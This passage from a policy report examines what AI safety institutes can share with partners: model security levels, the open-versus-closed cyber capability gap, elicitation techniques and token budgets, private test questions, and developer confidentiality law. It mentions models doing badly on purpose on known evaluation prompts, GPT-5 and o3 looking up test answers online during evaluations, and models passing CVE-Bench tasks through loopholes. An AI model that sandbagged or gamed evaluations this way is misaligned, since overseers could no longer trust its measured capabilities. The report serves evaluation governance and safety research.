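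Several projects have since built on that study. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns the top level into a first set of requirements for data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a purpose-built facility for running models at level 5, with features such as one-way data links. Outside estimates suggest that companies are well short of level 5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, thought most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent commentary, puts them at roughly level 3.

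Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the 2024 study from weights to methods, keeping its 38 routes and adding six. They concluded that methods are much harder to protect than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while a method also exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. The experts they consulted considered human spying and weaknesses in staffing and procedures highly feasible routes for every class of attacker. The top level of protection includes a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. An institute could hardly discuss a method with nine foreign partners under those conditions. The premise about leaks is therefore at least as strong for the most valuable methods as it is for weights, even though a stolen method is harder to use.

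### How long a secret keeps its value

Whether a leak would help a rival depends partly on when it happens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give a developer an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. According to their report, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which helps in estimating how long a method will stay valuable.

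Suppose a secret method lets a developer train an equally good model with k times less computing. At the average rate of progress, the rest of the field would make the same saving in:

8 × log₂(k) months

A method that halves the computing needed (k = 2) is therefore worth about eight months. One that saves 10% is worth a little over one month, and one that cuts computing tenfold is worth about 27 months. These estimates are rough because the rate may have changed since 2023, and a rival could add a stolen method to its own improvements and keep some of the benefit for longer.

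The most useful comparison for a closed model's weights is with the best model that anyone can download, because a criminal gains little by stealing a closed model if an open-weight one is already as good. In July 2026, AISI published its first public measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber abilities. It tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, found closed models that performed similarly, and measured the gap as the time between the open-weight and closed models' release dates.

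The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in software or breaking a weak code. Each model had five attempts at each task. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while eight called for experts with more than ten years' experience. The second was a group of simulated networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", contains about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

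On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. The institute therefore estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the closed frontier. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

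The institute regards the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they probably look slightly weaker than they are. Other measurements are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used outside data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 cyber tasks and found that open ones trailed by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. It also found that the length of task models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models were managing tasks about half as long.

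A gap of a few months can hide a large difference in ability, as Kimi K3's results in July showed. It reached step 17 of a simulated network on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11, but the best American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Two closed models released in April had made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that UK AISI had recorded, and open-weight models had not caught up with them. The gap looked smaller on other tests, including CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking exercises. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first exercises in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now done the same, according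 to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

The gap roughly limits what an attacker gains by stealing weights. On these tests, stealing a closed model released eight months ago would give an attacker little beyond what is already free to download. If the model had been released last week, the attacker could gain a head start of several months, and defenders would lose that time to prepare.

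The measurement provides much less evidence about whether secrecy works. Open-weight developers came within months of closed developers that kept their weights private, but the gap might have been much smaller if everyone had published everything. The measurement also doesn't show whether open-weight developers caught up through published research, their own ideas, stolen methods or distillation. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot caught up partly by training on answers from an Anthropic model, which no institute could have prevented by withholding details of the model's architecture. Release dates can also understate the lead, since a closed developer may use a model internally for months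 before selling it. The British institute tested only cyber abilities, so the gap could be different for biology or general reasoning.

A decision to withhold a detail needs a review date. An institute could reconsider withholding a model's weights once an open-weight model matches that model on the most dangerous abilities. A developer may keep using a training method in later models. Often only the developer knows whether its newest models still depend on the method, so the institute would have to ask.

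## Techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities

The institutes developed most techniques for drawing out a model's abilities themselves, so the main obstacle to sharing them is the risk of misuse rather than a promise to a developer. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share them.

### What elicitation is

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques for capability elicitation, which means getting a trained model to perform at its full ability in a test. An evaluator can prompt the model to plan or to split a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line, or have it produce several answers and keep the best. The evaluator can also put the model inside a scaffold, a program that passes it information, carries out the actions it chooses and prompts it to continue. A test without these aids would underestimate the model's abilities,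 because many users will have them.

Elicitation is supposed to reveal abilities a model already has. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can do this, but it can also add new abilities. Guidelines from METR (2024) suggest how to tell the difference. If a model fails a hacking task because it writes its commands in the wrong format, a few examples will correct the habit and help with almost any other task. METR calls this kind of failure "spurious" and tells evaluators to fix it. If the model fails because it misunderstands a technical concept, there is no obvious fix, and an evaluator who trains it on solutions to such problems may be teaching it a new ability. METR recommends making improvements on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another, so that it can't gain merely by learning the answers. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations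 as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Elicitation also differs from defeating safeguards, which means getting a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Institutes often receive a version without safeguards, as *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an online guide for developers, recommends. They then use elicitation to improve the model's performance on tasks it already attempts. The distinction affects what a leak could do, because a jailbreak targets a particular product, whereas a better scaffold has many legitimate uses. A criminal might need both to misuse a closed model, but would need only elicitation to misuse an open-weight model after undoing its training to refuse.

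Even with perfect elicitation, a score measures only what a model can do when someone wants it to. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes these capabilities from propensities, or what a model tends to do.

### How each technique changes a score

UK AISI cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Davidson and co-authors reported gains of that size in 2023, on models that are now several generations old. More recent experiments measure the effects of particular techniques.

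A prompt affects how a model approaches a question. In the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), three institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B the same reading test, which included questions with no answer. The UK institute used basic instructions, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The US institute told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining its instructions and got 82.7.

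Tools and scaffolds let a model act on what it finds. A model with a command line, for example, can search a server, read the error message and try again, rather than only suggest how to search. METR (2024) measured the effect on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. With similar simple scaffolds, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version completed 30%. When METR added more tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step, the June 2023 version completed 38%, an increase small enough to be chance. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than METR's simple one. The experiment suggests that a developer's own fine-tuning accounts for most of the easy gains, though METR warned that its results were not conclusive and expected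 substantial room for improvement.

Good scaffolds also take time to build. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR, in its later work on the length of tasks AI can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. Some of this work can now be automated. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The weaker model's average accuracy was 71.1% when Opus 4.7 used its lowest reasoning setting and 85.6% when it used its highest.

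Giving a model repeated attempts at a task raises its score. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The higher score reflects real danger only if the user can recognise the successful attempt. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone with ten different answers to a difficult chemistry question may have no way to tell which is right.

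A larger computing budget lets a model do more work on a task. Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Most of the team works at the UK institute. They used the same scaffold for every test and ran each model ten times on each task. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the scaffold summarised earlier work when the record became too long.

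| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
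| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The last two columns overlap, so their gains can't be added together. The FrontierMath figure is especially uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points if the model learned whether it was right and 9.3 if it didn't. The scoring is generous, since a model gets credit for its best answer even if it later replaces that answer with a worse one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

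The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already use large token budgets for them. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. A partner that received only one of these figures could misjudge how much compute matters.

Larger token budgets have a large effect on results in cybersecurity tests. UK AISI and Irregular gave models much bigger budgets than usual on private hacking tests. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. No model completed the simulated network "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have reported that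 none could do it.

UK AISI also estimated models' time horizons, meaning the length of hacking task they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at the larger budget. Tests with a token limit that was adequate for last year's models may therefore miss much of what this year's can do.

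### When two institutes get different scores

A partner that receives a score without the method can't tell whether a low score means a weak model or a weak test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats a claim about a model's abilities that doesn't say how they were elicited as a claim about one testing configuration. But a partner could leak the full method to someone who wants to draw out a dangerous ability or is building a competing product.

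Return to the invented hacking test, in which the first institute got the model to complete 19 of 40 tasks. Suppose it shares the tasks and the score with a partner but withholds its elicitation method. The partner tests the model after launch and gets 7. It might conclude that the first institute exaggerated the danger, or that its own team is incompetent. If it could change its settings one at a time, it might find this:

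| Partner's set-up | Tasks completed | What the partner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual method: one attempt, 1 million tokens, public version | 7 | Nothing |
| Budget raised to 20 million tokens | 11 | The token limit |
| Five attempts, counting any success | 14 | The number of attempts and the scoring rule |
| Safeguards switched off | 16 | Which version the first institute tested |
| Specialised hacking instructions and tools added | 19 | The recipe |

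The scores differ by 12 tasks. Nine of these come from settings that the first institute could describe in a few lines with almost no benefit to a criminal. The other three depend on the recipe. If the first institute discloses the settings and says that specialised instructions accounted for the other three tasks, the partner can interpret both scores without seeing the recipe. The partner would still need the developer's help to test a version without safeguards.

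The split depends partly on the order of the changes, because a larger budget might help more once the model has better tools. It also depends on the subject. If the recipe had accounted for 10 of the 12 tasks, the partner could have checked very little without it. An institute that wants to withhold a recipe should therefore measure how much of the score depends on it.

The three institutes that ran the Llama reading test also gave the model the same set of school mathematics problems, each with eight worked examples in the prompt. Singapore's score was 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs and found that their software extracted answers differently and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The scores alone could have revealed a problem, but the teams needed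 the code and logs to find its cause. They had little reason for secrecy, because the model and the questions were public and the subject was harmless. The case therefore shows that institutes can find errors by sharing their work, but not whether they would share as freely after testing a closed model on weapons.

The differences on the reading test remained because the institutes had chosen different prompts. The useful information from that test was the range of scores and the prompts used to get each one.

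Published settings also help outsiders judge disputed results. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas the developer's own results suggested about two. CAISI named its scaffold and reported a limit of 1 million "weighted" tokens, counted by its own formula, for two of the tests. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Because CAISI published the token limit, outsiders can see that it may have been too low to show the models' full hacking ability. Every model had the same limit, so CAISI's ranking is probably more reliable than its absolute scores. The British estimate of the same model's lag, about five months on narrow hacking tasks, used different tests, so elicitation is only one possible reason for the difference.

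### When secrecy is worthwhile

Many techniques are already public, so institutes have little reason to withhold them from partners. McFadyen and colleagues published their techniques in detail, including the point at which the scaffold summarises earlier work. UK AISI released parts of its evaluation software in June 2026, and the Network's guidance, NAAIMES (2026), covers elicitation. A record of what worked on a particular model is more sensitive, even if every technique in it is public. UK AISI has its researchers report failures as well as successes so that colleagues don't repeat the failures, and the same record could save an attacker weeks of work.

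Secrecy is also pointless if an attacker can buy the same improvement. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the UK institute's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A criminal gang can afford that and could think of running the model for longer without seeing a leaked document. But a partner that doesn't know the token limit may seriously misjudge the risk. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a large enough difference to change a decision about safety.

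How well a technique works on other models is harder to weigh. UK AISI described current methods as "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks". A technique tuned to one model may therefore be of little use to an attacker a year later, when the target models have changed. It would also be less useful to a partner testing the new models, although the partner would still need it to check the old score. Automation could further shorten the time for which secrecy is useful. If a strong model can write a good scaffold for a weaker one, an attacker has less need to steal the institute's scaffold, although the strong model may refuse to write one for an obviously dangerous purpose.

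The risk of misuse depends most on the subject of the test. General methods, such as allowing more attempts, asking for a plan or summarising earlier work, contain no knowledge of any particular subject. Domain-specific methods contain a specialist's knowledge, which may include a choice of tools, the order of steps, or corrections at the points where the model usually goes wrong. An institute could share all of this for an accounting test, but for a biological weapons test, the corrections might help someone cause harm even without the model. Thurnherr's concern that leaked methods could aid misuse applies mainly to material of this kind, and an institute could reasonably withhold it even if its partners then couldn't reproduce the score.

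Commercial rivals, by contrast, have more to gain from general methods. A better general scaffold could improve almost any product, while a recipe for breaking into a simulated network would do little for a company that sells a writing assistant. But leading developers probably have little to learn from an institute's scaffold, because their products depend on such work, and METR expected them to have "significantly better agents" than its own. A smaller company might learn more. General methods carry little risk mainly because so many are already public, so an institute that invents a new one should consider capability spillover before sending it to nine governments.

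UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) gives another reason for secrecy. The institute kept the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". A developer that knew exactly how an institute would prompt its model could train the model to do badly on those prompts while keeping the underlying ability. METR noted that active elicitation makes this harder, because the evaluator keeps looking for ways around a suspicious failure. The concern justifies withholding the exact prompts for a future test from the developer, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the token limit of a finished test from a partner.

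Since then, the institutes have moved towards openness. UK AISI reported in February 2026 that the Network's members had agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. Canada's ISED advises evaluators to document their methods, the exact configuration they tested, uncertainty and possible errors.

An institute can often let its partners check a score without revealing its techniques. It could publish two scores, one from a standard public set-up and one from its best effort. Partners could reproduce the first and see from the difference how much the private work had added. The institute could also let one trusted ally read the transcripts and confirm that the remaining failures were real. Only that ally would then share the sensitive material, and the other partners would have to trust its judgment. METR's guidelines include a similar third-party review, as well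 as a declaration that the evaluators know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

### Why institutes hide test questions

An institute that has published its whole method may still want to keep its test questions private, even harmless ones, because developers may train later models on leaked answers, deliberately or by accident.

A model can also look up the answers during the test. CAISI searched its old evaluation records for this and found it in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges with many solutions published online. NIST reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had completed challenges this way in three cases and its older o3 model in one. This can happen even if a test is too new for its answers to have been in the model's training data. An evaluator can prevent it by cutting off internet access, but the model could still use answers it has memorised.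 Keeping the questions private protects against both.

CAISI's DeepSeek results fit this concern but don't prove it. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. DeepSeek may have trained on public test material, or the model may be worse at PortBench's task, rewriting programs in another programming language.

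Fewer people can find the mistakes in a private test. In CVE-Bench, models were supposed to attack a server through a particular software flaw, but several passed some of the tasks without using it. The test's developers later released a version that closed such loopholes, and CAISI said it would adopt the changes in its own partly private version. People outside an institute cannot make such repairs to a test they have never seen.

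The Network avoided the problem in its third joint test by relying mostly on public material. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the part on fraud and leaks of personal information, institutes adapted tasks from existing datasets and Kenya contributed ten new ones. The institutes identified the tested models only by letter. Using public material worked because the members mainly wanted to learn how to test AI agents, so it mattered less if a model had already seen some of the tasks. For a test that will inform a decision about a dangerous model, an institute could show the questions to one partner to check and publish them after writing replacements. It should keep withholding any solutions that would work against real systems.

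## Company secrets and voluntary access to models

An institute is less free to share what a developer tells it in confidence than to share its own test questions, because the developer can stop supplying models. In November 2026, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The committee said voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the UK institute will see new models before release or hear about incidents.

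### The argument from trust

The argument for keeping company information away from the Network has four premises:

1. Developers want to keep some information secret.
2. They will discover or suspect that an institute is passing it to other governments.
3. They can respond by withholding their next model.
4. The lost access would harm safety more than the sharing helped.

Developers guard their secrets because they fear losing control over where the information goes next, but they share some of them on terms they accept. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, agreed to give the UK institute access to its proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research.

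A developer can't see what two governments share with each other, so it would probably learn of an unapproved disclosure only after a leak. But suspicion alone might make it cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded by leading AI companies, warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear that it will bring penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors. Developers have less to fear from sharing they expect. In April 2024, UK AISI announced that it and its American counterpart would test models jointly and share model access. Four months later, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute, which also planned to work with the British institute on feedback to both companies, according to MeriTalk.

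The evidence that developers can withdraw is much stronger. In autumn 2026, the UK institute's access was in doubt after Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 and the White House asked developers to hold back new models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the period of doubt at 17 days. Ministers negotiated with the companies and the US government, partly at a gathering that the King hosted in Scotland, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). But the reported cause was pressure from Washington, so the episode is little evidence of how developers would react if an institute shared their secrets.

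A developer that withdrew would also lose the institute's help in finding vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens in models before release. An unhappy developer might instead reduce access, for example by cutting testing from ten days to three or ending calls with its engineers. Partners would find this harder to notice than a refusal.

The last premise compares the size of a loss with the size of a gain, but the loss is only a possibility. Suppose sharing a document raises the chance of withdrawal by q, and the institute would then miss n evaluations, each worth v units of safety. Sharing makes sense if its benefit, G, is larger than the expected loss:

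G > q × n × v

If a developer that withdrew would miss eight evaluations worth 10 units each, the loss would be 80 units. Publishing a detailed technical note that raises the chance of withdrawal by 5 percentage points is then worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds 4 units. For a short summary that raises the chance by half a point, the threshold is 0.4 units. If two other developers would also withdraw, with the same loss from each, both thresholds triple. If the developer permits publication, the added chance of withdrawal is close to zero.

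Nobody outside the institutes can estimate q well. No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn because an institute passed on its secrets, but we would expect the same if institutes never pass them on.

### What the agreements reveal

The fullest public text is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then belonged. The memorandum runs for 36 months, is voluntary and has no legal force. It offers UK AISI "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models and more exchange of technical information. Its only rules on handling data concern privacy law and personal data, and it has no clause on trade secrets or on sharing with other governments. It leaves any separate binding agreements intact, so a confidential contract may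 cover these points. At the same time, UK AISI announced its own research memorandum with the company, which covers shared data and ideas and joint publications.

The American agreements are public only in outline. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI as a framework for formal collaboration. NIST gave a little more detail about the May 2026 agreements, which support information-sharing and testing in classified environments, and said that evaluators from across the US government may take part. A developer that signs one should therefore expect other American agencies to see some of its information, whatever the terms for foreign agencies.

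Agreements between governments are just as general. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) commits Australia and the UK to the aim of sharing information on emerging AI capabilities, risks and testing practices. A reader of both this overview and the Google DeepMind memorandum still couldn't tell whether the UK may share what it learns from the company with Australia.

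The public texts omit the terms that matter most to the argument from trust: whether an institute needs a developer's consent before sharing, whether it may share its own test results more freely than the developer's information, how long it keeps the material, and what happens after a breach. The British institute's general policy fills only part of this gap, because it covers publication rather than confidential exchanges with partners. In 2024 the institute planned to publish selected results, with restrictions on proprietary and security-related information, according to techUK (2024), a trade association. An institute could publish its standard confidentiality clause without revealing anything about a model, and developers and partners would then know which terms applied.

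### What the law permits between governments

Officials who handle company information have legal duties whether or not an agreement mentions them. Some of the laws that impose these duties restrict what governments can share with each other, while others apply only when a member of the public asks for a document.

| Law | What it protects | Sharing with another government |
|---|---|---|
| US Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets and other business information that federal staff learn through their work | Requires legal authority; the company's consent normally solves the problem |
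| Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government | Does not regulate it |
| British duty of confidence | Non-public information that someone supplied in confidence | Possible with consent, under a statutory power, or where the public interest is strong enough |
| Sections 41 and 43 of the UK Freedom of Information Act | Information supplied in confidence, trade secrets and commercial interests | Does not regulate it |
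| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Trade secrets, source code and other confidential information obtained under the Act | Possible where necessary, with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement |

The Trade Secrets Act has the harshest penalties. A federal employee who discloses protected information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency's regulations can provide that authority only if they are based on a power granted by Congress. The Network's *Mission Statement* is not a law, so an American official probably could not rely on its promise to share "as appropriate" as legal authority for a disclosure.

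Exemption 4 lets an agency refuse a public request for a company's confidential information. Since another Supreme Court ruling in 2019, the agency no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The information counts as confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The exemption covers only information from outside the government, so a score that the institute produced itself has weaker protection unless it reveals something the developer supplied. Other exemptions, such as the one for classified material, might still apply.

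British exemptions work in a similar way, and recent decisions by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which hears complaints about refusals, favoured secrecy. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) let the government withhold information about its evaluation of AI tools for asylum applications, partly because someone had supplied information in confidence. ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) rejected a complaint about DSIT's refusal to release records of ministers' meetings with Amazon. DSIT had cited commercial interests among other grounds. Neither case involved the AI Security Institute, but both suggest that public requests in Britain pose little risk to developers. If the institute sends a document abroad, the developer must also trust foreign officials to apply their own country's exemptions.

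Article 78 is the only one of these rules that sets conditions for sharing confidential information with foreign governments. It allows the European Commission and member states to exchange it with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The British and American institutes are not regulators, so it is unclear whether they would qualify. Although these institutes test the most models, the EU's AI Office could find it legally easier to share a developer's secrets with a foreign regulator that has never tested one.

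An institute could avoid most of these difficulties by asking each developer at the start for permission to share specified results with named partners. It would then need further permission only in unusual cases.

### Trade secrets and embarrassing facts

American, British and EU law define a trade secret in broadly the same way, as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. An unpublished training method easily meets this definition. The discovery that a simple prompt defeats a model's safeguards usually fits it poorly, because although the developer might lose customers if the news got out, a rival couldn't use it to build a better product. The prompt itself may still be too dangerous to share.

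One way to identify a commercial secret is to ask who would act on the information. It is a commercial secret if a competitor could use it to copy something or change its own plans. If the likely result is criticism, a lawsuit or questions from a regulator, the company mainly wants to avoid embarrassment. That is a weak reason to withhold a safety finding from another government, although ignoring the company's wishes could still damage cooperation.

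At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to be open with the public about how they implement the other commitments. The promise has an exception for disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under the commitments, a company therefore can't withhold information solely because it is commercially sensitive, but must also weigh the benefit of disclosing it.

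The exception applies only to public disclosure. Companies should still give the more detailed information to "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". For Anthropic and OpenAI, the home government is the US government. The UK and other members of the Network could also count as trusted actors, but they aren't guaranteed the information. The commitments are voluntary, and companies make the first judgment about what is disproportionate.

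Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, applied the exception to facts that a company knows before it starts training a frontier model:

| Fact | Use to a government | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Lets an institute reserve staff for testing | Hints at the release date and costs |
| Amount of computing power | Shows whether the model crosses a legal threshold | Hints at performance and costs |
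| Description of the training data | Could reveal, for example, a biological weapons risk | Rivals could learn about valuable datasets |
| Expected abilities and risks | Gives time to prepare | Hints at performance and costs |
| Location and size of the computing cluster | Helps protect it from attack | Hints at costs; might help an attacker |
| Security measures | Shows whether the model is safe from theft | Details might help an attacker |
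| Who will test the model, and for how long | Shows whether testing will be adequate | Little, since companies usually publish this later |

Training data is the hardest to classify. Companies say that their datasets give them an advantage, which is plausible when they have paid for exclusive material. Belfield also notes the allegation that greater openness could reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits, so the same document could contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing fact. An institute could tell its partners that the data includes virus genomes without saying where the company got them. This would share the main safety information and protect most of the commercial value.

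Belfield's ratings are reasoned judgments about what companies "may" consider sensitive and are not based on a survey. They also concern what companies should disclose, and a developer might tell its home government something it would not want nine other governments to know. Still, some of the information in the table, such as a release date, is only temporarily sensitive.

### How competing companies agreed to share

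If fear of rivals made sharing impossible, the rivals themselves should find it hardest. Yet in March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about AI dangers. The participants in the pilot were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
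- threats, such as groups trying to gain unauthorised access to models
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Companies were able to agree partly because the scope of the information sharing is narrow. None of the categories requires a company to share a training recipe or a model's architecture. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, evaluations and safety research. A company may use a rival's warning to make its own model safer, but not for other purposes. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Members can also expect useful warnings in return, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on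 another's.

Competition law was a serious obstacle to companies working together on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter them, even if the fear is unfounded. Anthropic had asked US regulators for guidance on what they would allow. Belfield argues that giving sensitive information to a government, rather than privately to selected competitors, should raise no antitrust concerns.

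It is harder to judge how well the agreement works. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no figures or examples. Felstead found very few public details about how the exchange operates, and outsiders can't tell whether members share their most serious problems or only minor ones.

The Network could copy some of this design by replacing "as appropriate" with a short list of categories and permitted uses. A developer would then know that a warning about a jailbreak might reach the institute in Tokyo but could be used only to test or protect models. The three categories are also close to what institutes study.

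Reciprocity is harder to copy, because the British and American institutes can offer a developer test results and perhaps intelligence about attackers, while a small institute that receives the same warning may have nothing to give back. Regulation is a further difficulty. The Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part could trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The EU belongs to the Network, and its AI Office is a regulator, so a developer that told the UK institute about a flaw could also be telling the body that can fine it in Europe. An agreement could bar recipients from using shared warnings as evidence for a penalty, though a regulator might reasonably refuse to ignore a serious danger it had learned about. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

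Technology might reduce the need for trust. CAISI is working with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data without its owner handing it over. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes research into evaluating a system while the model, the data or the test stays confidential. A partner could run its own test on a closed model and receive only the score. This would help with evaluation, but not when a partner needs an explanation from the developer's engineers.

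### Replacing goodwill with a legal duty

A legal duty to provide models would undermine the third premise of the trust argument, because developers could no longer respond to unwelcome sharing by withdrawing access. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Britain to turn its institute into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The EU has partly established such a duty through its AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them in certain circumstances, and fine providers that refuse access.

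Compulsory access to models could also make an institute more independent. Araujo and colleagues reported criticism that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. An institute that needs a company's goodwill to get access to its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. It may also withhold an embarrassing result from partners and call it a trade secret.

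In October 2026 the British government proposed adding AI provisions to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the provisions would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those that refused. The powers could apply to a developer whose model an energy company or data centre relies on. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest purpose: learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

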